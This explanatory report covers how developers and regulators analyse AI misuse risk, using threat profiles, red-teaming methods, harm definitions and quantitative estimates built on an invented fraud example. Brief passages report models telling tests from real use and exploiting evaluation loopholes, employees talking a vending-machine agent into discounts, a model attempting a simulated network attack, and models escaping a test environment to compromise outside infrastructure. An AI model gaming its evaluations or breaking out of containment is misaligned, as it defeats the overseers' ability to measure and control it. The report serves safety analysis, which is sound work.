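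The developer begins before training the model, by looking at models already in use that are likely to have similar abilities and at what people have done with them. It then writes threat profiles, each describing an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks for which the model would be useful, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles. A criminal gang and a government, for example, would make different use of a model that finds flaws in software.

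Fraud makes a simple example. Suppose a gang sends false invoices to small firms in another country:

| Task | What holds the gang back now | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose firms | Very little, since directories are public | Little |
| Write a believable message | Nobody in the gang writes the language well | Much |
| Answer the firm's questions | Staff time | Much |
| Collect the money | Banks close suspicious accounts | Almost nothing |

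The last row matters most. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gang now writes to 1,000 firms a week and one in 200 pays, which makes five payments. Its bank accounts can take eight payments a week before the banks react. With a model, the gang could write to 10,000 firms a week and 50 might be willing to pay, but it could still collect only eight payments. The harm would rise by 60%, even though the gang could write to ten times as many firms. A richer gang with more accounts would need its own profile.

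The U.S. AI Safety Institute makes the same point about graver harms, which often require equipment, materials or distribution that a model cannot supply. Existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the developer does. The developer also has to subtract what the actor could do with other tools. If ordinary translation software already writes passable invoices, only the improvement on that software counts. The institute calls the remaining risk marginal risk, and researchers call the part that concerns the actor's abilities uplift.

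Applying the vocabulary of product safety to deliberate misuse takes some care. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the model's capability as the hazard, because the same capability can serve good or bad ends. Knowledge of biology helps medical researchers and could help someone who wants to spread disease, just as boiling water can cook food or scald a child. The hazardous situation then begins when a person with the motive and the other means to cause harm gets access to the capability.

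### Testing the step the model would ease

A threat profile is a guess until somebody tests it. The first test is a capability evaluation, which measures how well the model performs the task in question. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with quick automated tests that could show the model lacks the ability, and moving on to slower, more realistic ones if they don't. For the gang, the developer might first check the grammar of a hundred business letters, then ask owners of small firms which letters they believed.

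Testers should also try to get the best performance out of the model, by improving its instructions, giving it software tools or training it further, because an attacker may do the same. If attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer has to allow for the difference. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that does well on a quiz about a dangerous subject may be of little help with the practical work. Trials that compare how people perform with and without the model measure that help more directly.

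Red-teaming then tests the safeguards. The institute recommends giving a team a definite goal, the expertise to reach it and a reward for succeeding. The team should be independent of the developer and have at least as much information as an attacker would. If it has less time or money than a real attacker, the developer can compensate with extra access or an easier task. In many subjects the team has to work on a harmless substitute, because the real task would be dangerous or illegal. The substitute must be at least as easy as the real task, because a team could fail at a harder one even if the safeguards would not prevent the real misuse.

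The lowest level of access at which the team succeeds is the most useful result for the next decision. Success through the public chatbot is a problem for the launch, whereas if the team needs the model's weights, the problem is theft or open release.

After launch, the provider monitors how people use the model. The institute suggests using inexpensive automated filters to flag suspicious requests and people to review the flagged requests, which also limits how many private conversations anyone reads. The provider then uses the findings to update its threat profiles. For example, if the findings show that the invoice gangs mainly use the model to answer victims' questions, a provider that had worried more about the first message should shift its effort to those replies.

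Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so these tests could miss a dangerous capability. In car testing, drivers may also behave better when someone is watching, but the car can't detect the test.

Brundage and colleagues compare a company that evaluates its own safety claims to a pupil grading their own homework. They want outside auditors with access to confidential information, and they want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A finding may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest.

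### NIST, the EU Code and company frameworks

The EU has its own procedure for the most capable models, set out in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show compliance by other means. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only five to 15 companies would fall under the duties it covers. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

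Signatories first identify a model's systemic risks and write scenarios for each. They then gather information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews. They also evaluate the model, map the paths to harm, and estimate how probable and severe the harm is. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance, with a safety margin.

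The third source is company frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. According to Chin, the frameworks generally rely on assessing certain capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas on which its members agree: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

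| | NIST AI 800-1 | EU Code of Practice | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A malicious actor and a chain of tasks | A large-scale risk, with or without a malicious actor | A dangerous capability |
| Main subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children and of people who have not consented | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other risks the provider identifies | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour |
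| If the risk is too high | Consider changing or delaying the release | Do not proceed until it is acceptable | Usually add safeguards set out for that level of capability |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Mostly none |

An analyst's starting point affects what they find. An analyst who starts with actors will notice that the invoice gang depends on bank accounts, which a test of writing ability would never reveal. Starting with capabilities may reveal a new skill before any criminal has thought of using it. The Code requires signatories to do both, by writing scenarios and by running open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

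The Code's drafters prefer "risk modelling" to "threat modelling", which has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin considers the distinction important because "threat" implies that someone is making the threat. The word would not suit harm that nobody intends, such as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice to people who trust it.

The Code is also stricter about outside access. Signatories give independent evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, so that they can measure what an attacker might be able to do after bypassing the others. For model theft, the Code defines the minimum opponent as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Developers can test their defences much more easily against this description than against a general reference to "hackers".

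The limits on release are looser than they sound because the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as a provider does under the draft standard prEN 18228. The signatory must justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office and define at least one risk level above any the model has reached.

### Agents that act through other software

An AI agent can advise a malicious user and also carry out tasks itself, such as sending fraudulent invoices and answering the replies. A threat profile for an agent therefore needs to show which accounts and programs the agent can use. The signatories of the EU Code recognise that they should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, what other software a customer may build a signatory's model into.

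The more steps an agent can complete alone, the less skill its user needs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to measure how far models could get in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. CAISI found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

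A model that completes 17 steps on average leaves a novice stuck at that point, but a professional could take over and finish the job in less time. A threat profile that names the actor shows this difference, unlike a single score for the model.

People can also misuse an agent they don't own. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These incidents were hardly crimes, but an analyst who considered only misuse by the owner would have missed them, because the employees and journalists did not own the agent. In product safety terms, the owner's loss is damage to property only in a loose sense. The same weakness in a factory's purchasing agent could lead to a delivery of the wrong chemicals.

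Agents that work with other agents are harder still to analyze. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a response to the first draft of the NIST guidance, the Center for Data Innovation asked for advice on misuse that spreads through networks of agents. If one agent accepts a false invoice and passes it to a second agent that pays bills, the second may be working exactly as its supplier intended. A control diagram from system-theoretic process analysis would show the connection, but only if whoever draws it knows that both agents are there.

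*Regulating AI Agents* finds that the EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. But the Code applies to the model's developer, and customers usually decide whether to let an agent take actions such as paying bills.

### Design, guards and terms of use

The order of measures in product safety is design, then guards, then information. Two releases in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the first two.

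In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to attack software grew steadily with that training. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. This is a design measure because it aims to weaken the hazard itself.

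The company then measured the effect of the removal, which few developers have done in public. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in common software, and the model gets three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the remaining risk may still be too high.

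Some of the ability probably comes from general programming skill, since understanding how a program works helps a person understand how it breaks. Moonshot could not remove that skill without ruining the product.

Anthropic dealt with this problem by using safeguards and limiting who can reach the hazardous capabilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share one underlying model and the same hazard. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

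A security firm that looks for holes in a hospital's network needs much the same skill as someone who wants to break in, so removing that skill from a model would also remove an intended use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of providing riskier versions of a model to lower-risk users in settings that are easier to monitor.

An access check creates its own misuse scenarios. An employee of an approved firm may turn to crime or lose a password to a criminal. Honest people outside the approved firms are also likely to be refused when they ask about their own systems. Anthropic has to keep monitoring both groups, and its analysis of Mythos should not assume that approval rules out misuse.

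Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is hard to place in the order of safety measures. It changes the model, as a design measure does, but usually leaves the capability in place. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes such safeguards as often brittle. It makes more sense to treat refusals as a guard and to back them with separate filters and account checks.

Usage policies are the information step, telling customers what they may not do with a model, such as committing fraud or making weapons. A policy deters a criminal even less than a warning label deters someone from standing on a chair, because the person on the chair wants to avoid an accident. It is more useful to honest customers who are unsure of the limits. It also gives the provider grounds to close an account, which makes it part of a guard, but only if someone is looking for violations.

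### When anyone can download the weights

When it launched K3.1 Pro, Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, by 4 November 2026. Once weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's filters, an account or a record that the developer can read. In the example at the start of this section, the fraudster would have no account to close after the fifth attempt and would pay only for electricity to make the other 95.

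Safeguards built into a model are copied along with it, but the new owner can train the model further, which may weaken them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests training methods that make the safeguards harder to weaken. It also points out that developers have very few options for withdrawing a model once its weights are widely available. Moonshot cannot update a copy on someone else's computer the way Tesla could update its recalled cars over the internet.

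This is a reason to put more weight on design when releasing a model openly, and Moonshot did so. The institute also suggests offering the model through the company's own service first and watching how people use it. Moonshot did this too, but its schedule allowed less than two weeks, which is a short time to discover how criminals will use the model.

Moonshot also defended releasing a model that still solves 81% of the tasks. In Maier's summary, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it does not extend what the most capable models can do. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, including teams that check old software nobody else reviews. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that the comparison with closed models rests on Moonshot's internal test and that outsiders cannot check it.

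A comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. An attacker who must get past filters and account checks cannot make full use of a closed model, so the fairer baseline is what the attacker can already download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. On that one test, the removal took K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it, which makes the 9.5-point drop more important than it first appears.

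But this baseline moves, because if each company may release any model slightly weaker than the strongest open model, one careless release loosens the limit for everyone. The EU Code similarly exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. This rule is sensible for a single model, since guarding it achieves little when a better one is public, but it does not protect against a steady rise in the capabilities of public models.

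### If every misuse is foreseeable

One objection to the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is that it covers almost any misuse of a general-purpose model. A chair has a few predictable misuses, and the word "foreseeable" separates them from the odd ones. But by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If one in a million of them tried a particular crime in a given week, there would be at least 700 attempts, so a provider can predict that somebody will try almost anything. The provider also has no single intended use to contrast with the rest. According to the objection, the term therefore doesn't help a provider decide what to analyse or a court decide what the provider should have done.

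One reply is that the term "foreseeable misuse" was never meant to determine a supplier's response by itself. Under ISO/IEC's procedure, the supplier includes a misuse in the analysis if it is foreseeable, then decides what to do about it based on the estimated risk. Many cases drop out at that stage because the model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existed without it. For example, people will certainly use a language model to write rude letters to their neighbours, but they could already write such letters without one, so a provider can record this misuse and take no further action.

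A threat profile also needs to specify more than a type of crime. The prediction that someone will use the model for fraud is easy to make but nearly useless. It is more useful to predict that a gang without a writer in the victim's language will use the model to answer questions, because the provider can test that step and perhaps obstruct it. Prediction at this level of detail is difficult because customers build models into systems the developer never considered. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges this difficulty by listing generality first among the challenges. The objection therefore holds for kinds of misuse but not for particular routes to harm, many of which a competent provider could miss.

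Providers can also restore some of the missing contrast between intended use and misuse by saying what a model is for. Fable and Mythos have different intended users, and that difference shows which requests are misuse of each. Signatories of the EU Code must report how they intend a model to operate, including the topics it should refuse. The Center for Data Innovation proposed distinguishing predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from the risks of chatbots, which depend more on context. That could help a provider decide what to test before release and what to monitor afterwards, though many misuses would fall into both categories.

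These replies justify keeping the procedure, but they also mean that foreseeability plays a smaller part in selecting which misuses to analyse for a general-purpose model than for a chair. The selection depends mostly on judgements about marginal risk and severity, which the provider usually makes. The EU Code and the company frameworks narrow it further by listing the gravest dangers. An invoice fraud that ruins a small firm is easy to foresee and fits the NIST method well, but it would be unlikely to appear on those lists.

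## Which harms are counted, 2014 to 2026

Invoice fraud costs a small firm money but injures nobody, so whether an analyst records the loss depends on the list of harms they use. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) lists injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. Later texts on AI have different lists because they were written for different purposes.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary, and NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks, both define what makes a system safe. The EU's AI Act has one list of harms for risk management and another for the incidents providers must report. The OECD defined AI incidents in 2024 so that governments could compare their records. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) sets out the losses for which people can claim compensation when a product is defective. California's SB 53,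 a 2025 law on the most capable models, and company policies such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focus on catastrophes.

| Text | People | Property | Environment | Rights and other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Injury or damage to health | Yes | Yes | No |
| TS 5723 and NIST, on safety | Danger to life or health | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST, on risk | Harm to individuals, groups and society | Not named separately | Yes | Civil liberties and rights; harm to organisations |
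| AI Act, risk duties | Health and safety | Not named | Not named | Fundamental rights |
| prEN 18228 (draft standard) | Health and safety | If the damage can affect people | If the damage can affect people | Fundamental rights |
| AI Act, serious incident | Death or serious harm to health | Serious harm | Serious harm | Breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
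| OECD, AI incident | Injury or harm to health | Yes | Yes | Human, labour and intellectual property rights; communities; critical infrastructure |
| Product Liability Directive | Death and injury, including recognised psychological damage | Yes, unless purely professional | No | Loss of private data |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in one incident | No | No |
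| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No |

### Safety under "defined conditions"

NIST takes its definition of safety from TS 5723, under which a system is safe if it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The list is almost the same as Guide 51's, probably because ISO/IEC drew the terms from their existing vocabularies and did not write them for AI.

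The rest of NIST's definition differs more from Guide 51's. It refers to danger, which is closer to a hazardous situation than to harm, so a near miss already counts as a safety failure. Someone also has to define the conditions. A chair maker who defined them as "one person, seated" could call a chair safe even if it tipped over whenever anyone stood on it. Guide 51 prevents this by making foreseeable misuse part of the analysis. An assessor using NIST's wording can get the same result by including foreseeable misuses in the conditions.

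NIST counts many more kinds of harm under risk in general than under safety. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, lists harms to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, and its examples of negative impacts include threats to civil liberties. A recruitment tool that discriminates is therefore a risk under the framework but not a safety problem, and an assessor who read only the safety section would miss it.

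These lists may change. According to the notice on the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's definition of safety mentions none of these, so the revision could leave it unchanged.

### Two lists in the AI Act

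Article 9 leaves out property and the environment. In the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC count damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only when it can affect people, and they include data and equipment in property.

The Act's definition of a serious incident has no such condition. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. CEN-CENELEC reproduce this definition, so their draft contains both lists.

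Suppose the hypothetical water controller lets a tank overflow into a protected stream that nobody drinks from or swims in. Under the draft standard, its provider could have left this out of the risk analysis. But if the fish die and the harm is serious, the provider must report the incident within 15 days, investigate it, assess its risk and correct the fault. The provider might therefore first assess the overflow after the damage is done, even though an inexpensive tank alarm could have prevented it.

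The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus limits "safety components" to AI that is likely to harm the health and safety of people or property. A pump controller could therefore be high-risk because it might burst pipes, yet the risk duties that follow would not mention damage to property.

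A provider can narrow the gap by appealing to fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and calls for a high level of environmental protection, and Recital 48 of the Act treats environmental protection as relevant to how severe a harm is. However, few engineers would think to describe environmental damage, such as dead fish, as a rights issue. It is simpler to start the risk analysis from the list of serious incidents, since the provider will have to watch for those harms anyway.

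### When harm is serious

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how serious a harm has to be before a provider must report it. To count as serious, damage to property must leave it unusable for its purpose and cause a loss of more than 5% of the purchase price. If a leak damages a factory machine that cost €400,000, for example, the machine must be unusable and the loss must exceed €20,000. The assessor also considers whether the owner can restore the property, whether it has cultural value, and whether anyone's livelihood depends on it.

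The Act's definition does not require a breach of rights to be serious, but the Commission would count only breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. A recruitment tool that excludes women would count, while one that wrongly rejected a single applicant probably would not, even though the harm to that person could be just as great. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that needed no action.

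The Commission would limit reporting to harm that arises from using a system for its intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and would exclude "wrong, unexpected use". A provider that overlooked a misuse in its risk analysis therefore has a motive to call it unexpected when somebody gets hurt. An authority could answer that the harm must be reported if the provider could have foreseen the misuse, even if it did not.

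According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, reporting starts on the same postponed dates as the other duties for high-risk systems, and the guidance is still a draft.

### The OECD's wider net

The OECD's definition of an AI incident resembles the Act's, and the Commission wants to keep the two aligned where possible. According to the OECD article *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm does not have to be serious, and the OECD also counts harm to communities, labour rights and intellectual property. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) has separate draft definitions for serious incidents and disasters.

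The word "development" covers harm before anyone uses a product. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An analyst looking only for misuse by customers would have missed this harm, because no customer was involved. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

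The OECD uses "hazard" differently from product safety engineers. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose that the user does not take. Under Guide 51, the wrong dose would be the hazard, even if nobody had asked for it. An OECD count of hazards is therefore a count of events, while a safety analysis lists possible sources of harm.

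### What people can claim for

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death and personal injury caused by a defective product, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also claim for damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally.

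Loss of data is the least familiar of these harms. Suppose an AI agent tidying a computer deletes ten years of family photographs. No one is hurt and the computer still works, so an analyst using Guide 51 would have to decide whether photographs are property. Under the Directive, their loss counts as damage. If the same agent deletes a shop's customer records, the shop has no claim under the Directive because it uses the records for work, but the agent's provider should still analyse both kinds of loss.

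The Directive leaves out other harms that appear in the AI Act. Discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not by itself give anyone a claim under the Directive, though it may under other laws. The firm that paid the false invoice would therefore get nothing under the Directive. The Directive also has no category for environmental harm, so it covers the loss of fish only if someone owned them.

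### Fifty deaths or thousands

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it results from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for New York's RAISE Act.

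OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold than California does. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in its first scaling policy in 2023. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far short of either company's threshold.

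Many thresholds in company frameworks contain no figures for harm. Anterola and colleagues compare what three companies wrote about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but does not quantify it. OpenAI's describes abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, even if both companies measured it the same way.

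High thresholds help a developer concentrate on the events that would be hardest to recover from, but they exclude harm spread across many small incidents. If criminals used a model for 100,000 invoice frauds of $20,000 each, firms would lose $2 billion. No single fraud would come near SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and criminals using the model as a tool would not fit the law's list of causes. A provider that analysed only catastrophes would have no reason to record these frauds.

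### Three kinds of environmental damage

AI can damage the environment when it controls a physical process, as in the overflow at the waterworks or a chemical plant whose controller releases gas to relieve pressure. Guide 51, NIST's definition of safety and the OECD's definition of an incident all cover such damage. The AI Act's incident rules cover it only if it is serious. The Commission would judge seriousness by the earlier condition of the place and by how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. A spill that kills common fish in a stream that recovers within a month might not count as serious, but the same spill in the last habitat of a rare crayfish probably would. Twelve small spills a year could go unreported if the provider judged each one separately.

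Misuse of a system that controls nothing can do similar damage. A farmer might ask a general chatbot how much pesticide to use, trust the answer without checking the label, and spray beside a river. Guide 51's method would cover this, because the behaviour is predictable and the guide counts damage to the environment as harm. The AI Act's risk duties would not, because a general chatbot is not normally high-risk, and the safety frameworks for general-purpose models concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who followed only the Act and those frameworks would not ask how many farmers do this.

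Running AI also consumes electricity, and often water for cooling, even when the system works and users follow the instructions. The texts cover this consumption least well. NIST lists the energy and environmental implications of heavy computing among the risks that AI shares with other software. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, but the requirement does not mention water. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so planned consumption would not count, however large. The OECD's term "circumstance" is broad enough to include a data centre that drains a river, but it is harder to apply to a data centre's ordinary share of a national electricity supply.

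Routine consumption fits awkwardly into hazard analysis because its probability is one, so the risk estimate depends entirely on severity, which varies by place. Suppose a data centre evaporates a million litres of water a day. Nobody would notice the loss from a large river, but it would be a fifth of the flow of a dry-valley stream that carries five million litres a day in August.

The assessor also needs a baseline for an AI system's energy use. NIST makes this point about AI that replaces human work, and it applies to energy as well. If an AI water controller's computers use 30 kilowatt-hours a day and its scheduling saves 400 in pumping, counting only the computers would make an improvement look like damage. A life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's resource use from manufacture to disposal, suits such comparisons better than a misuse analysis. Consumption belongs in the misuse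 analysis when predictable behaviour drives it up, as when an office leaves an agent retrying a failed task all weekend, which a spending limit would stop.

### Can probability times severity handle rights?

Applying the usual estimate of risk to distress, discrimination or the loss of public trust is controversial.

One objection to counting less tangible harms is that they are hard to measure. *Name it to tame it* describes psychological harms as less tangible and harder to quantify than a physical injury. NIST warns that simple measures can leave out differences between groups, and that some of the people affected never use the system. There is also an objection of principle. It would be strange to accept a system that rejects one woman a year for being a woman, even though a designer may accept a chair that breaks one wrist a year. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual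 Harm under the EU AI Act*, asks how much bias or intrusion into privacy could be an acceptable residual risk. He notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for such harms and argues that weighing them against AI's benefits takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

Defenders of the method can reply that assessing physical harm has always required judgment as well as measurement. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the current values of society, and somebody has to decide how many bruises equal a broken hip. SB 53 goes further by pairing a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries with one of $1 billion, which works out at $20 million a person. Leaving a harm out because it is hard to measure is also risky, since people can easily treat an empty cell in a risk table as zero.

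Psychological harm fits the method fairly well once it becomes an illness, because doctors can diagnose it and analysts can count cases, though it may be hard to tell how far the AI system contributed. The Directive requires the harm to be medically recognized, and the Commission counts a psychological disease as serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Distress that never becomes an illness fits less well, and both definitions mostly leave it out.

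ISO/IEC's procedure for estimating risk only partly covers discrimination. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recruitment tool assesses 10,000 suitable applicants, 500 of whom have career gaps. It wrongly rejects 100 of those 500 (20%) and 190 of the other 9,500 (2%). The overall error rate of 2.9% sounds tolerable, but applicants with gaps are ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The procedure calls for a separate estimate for each group of users, so an analyst who followed it would find the difference. The estimate cannot settle whether the difference is acceptable, because the law may forbid it however few people it affects. CEN-CENELEC seem to recognise this, since their draft has a separate annex on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

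The method works worst for harm to society as a whole. If people use an image generator to make thousands of fake news photographs, each viewer may trust real photographs slightly less. No particular person is in a hazardous situation, and there is no single event whose probability an analyst could estimate. The misuse is still foreseeable, so a provider can count the fakes, label them and make them harder to produce without estimating how much trust was lost.

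## Estimating the risk of misuse, 2023 to 2026

After deciding which harms to count, an analyst still has to estimate how likely and how severe they are. For machine parts, engineers can run thousands of samples until some break, and count the failures. Aviation sets its limits as failure rates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

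Failure rates for faults such as loose wires don't apply to misuse, because people choose to misuse a system. Fraudsters attack more often when attacks become cheaper or more profitable. They also adapt to safeguards, so a failure rate from a test may soon be out of date.

The worst misuses also have no past cases to count. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. The risk could still be above zero, because if such attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a one in 20 chance of going 30 years without one.

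### The harm that AI adds

Researchers have responded by putting a number on marginal risk. They take one misuse scenario, estimate the yearly harm it would cause without AI and with it, and subtract the first figure from the second. Each estimate is a product:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Expected harm is an average over many possible years. An attack with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a year has an expected harm of $1 million for that year, though the actual damage would be either zero or $1 billion.

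Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 fraudsters each try to cheat ten people a year, that one attempt in 100 succeeds, and that a victim loses $2,000. A language model then draws in 500 more fraudsters, doubles the number of attempts each one makes and makes the messages more convincing:

Without AI: 1,000 × 10 × 1% × $2,000 = $200,000 a year.

With AI: 1,500 × 20 × 1.5% × $2,000 = $900,000 a year.

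The added harm is $700,000. Every figure in the second line is a guess, so the analyst should change one at a time and keep the other three inputs the same, as in the table below.

| Input with AI | Low guess | Added harm | High guess | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | $400,000 | 2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Attempts each | 10 | $250,000 | 60 | $2,500,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | $400,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 |
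| Loss per fraud | $1,500 | $475,000 | $3,000 | $1,150,000 |

The number of attempts affects the result most because it has the widest range. The chance of success cannot exceed 100%, but a program can send messages day and night, and nobody knows how many fraudsters would use one that way. An analyst with a spare week should therefore study how often fraudsters already use such programs rather than refine the estimate of the average loss.

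The multiplication also assumes that the inputs don't affect one another, but a wave of fraud makes banks and potential victims more cautious. If the chance of success fell from 1% to a third of 1%, three times as many attempts would cause no added harm.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI have turned this subtraction into a six-step procedure. The right-hand column shows it applied to the fraud example.

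| Step | What the analysts do | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of actor, target and attack, and keep a representative few | Small-time fraudsters cheat individuals by message |
| 2. Build the model | Break each scenario into actors, attempts, steps that must succeed, and damage | The four inputs above |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Use past cases, incident reports and statistics from before AI | $200,000 a year |
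| 4. Choose indicators | Match each input to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models | A test of persuasive writing |
| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Ask experts what each level of test performance would do to each input | Success rises from 1% to 1.5% |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat many times | A spread of results around $700,000 |

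The fifth step turns test scores into probabilities. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them. They then ask each expert to imagine a model that solves a given task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at harder ones. The expert estimates how likely criminals with full access to this model would be to succeed at a particular step of the attack.

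In the fraud example, the experts might answer 1.1% for a model that can write a plain business letter, and 1.5% for one that can also calm a suspicious customer. The analysts draw a line through these answers, which lets them estimate the figure for each new model without asking the experts again. A model whose score falls halfway between the two tasks gets 1.3%.

Experts tend to be overconfident, so the questioning is designed to account for this. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They answer alone, discuss the answers as a group, and then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the crime in question, so Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts.

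To test one part of the process, the researchers gave a security expert 12 baseline probabilities to review without telling him that they had falsified three. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about the baseline estimates in cybersecurity, where experts have seen many attacks. It is weaker evidence about the estimates for attacks that use AI, because no one has long experience with them.

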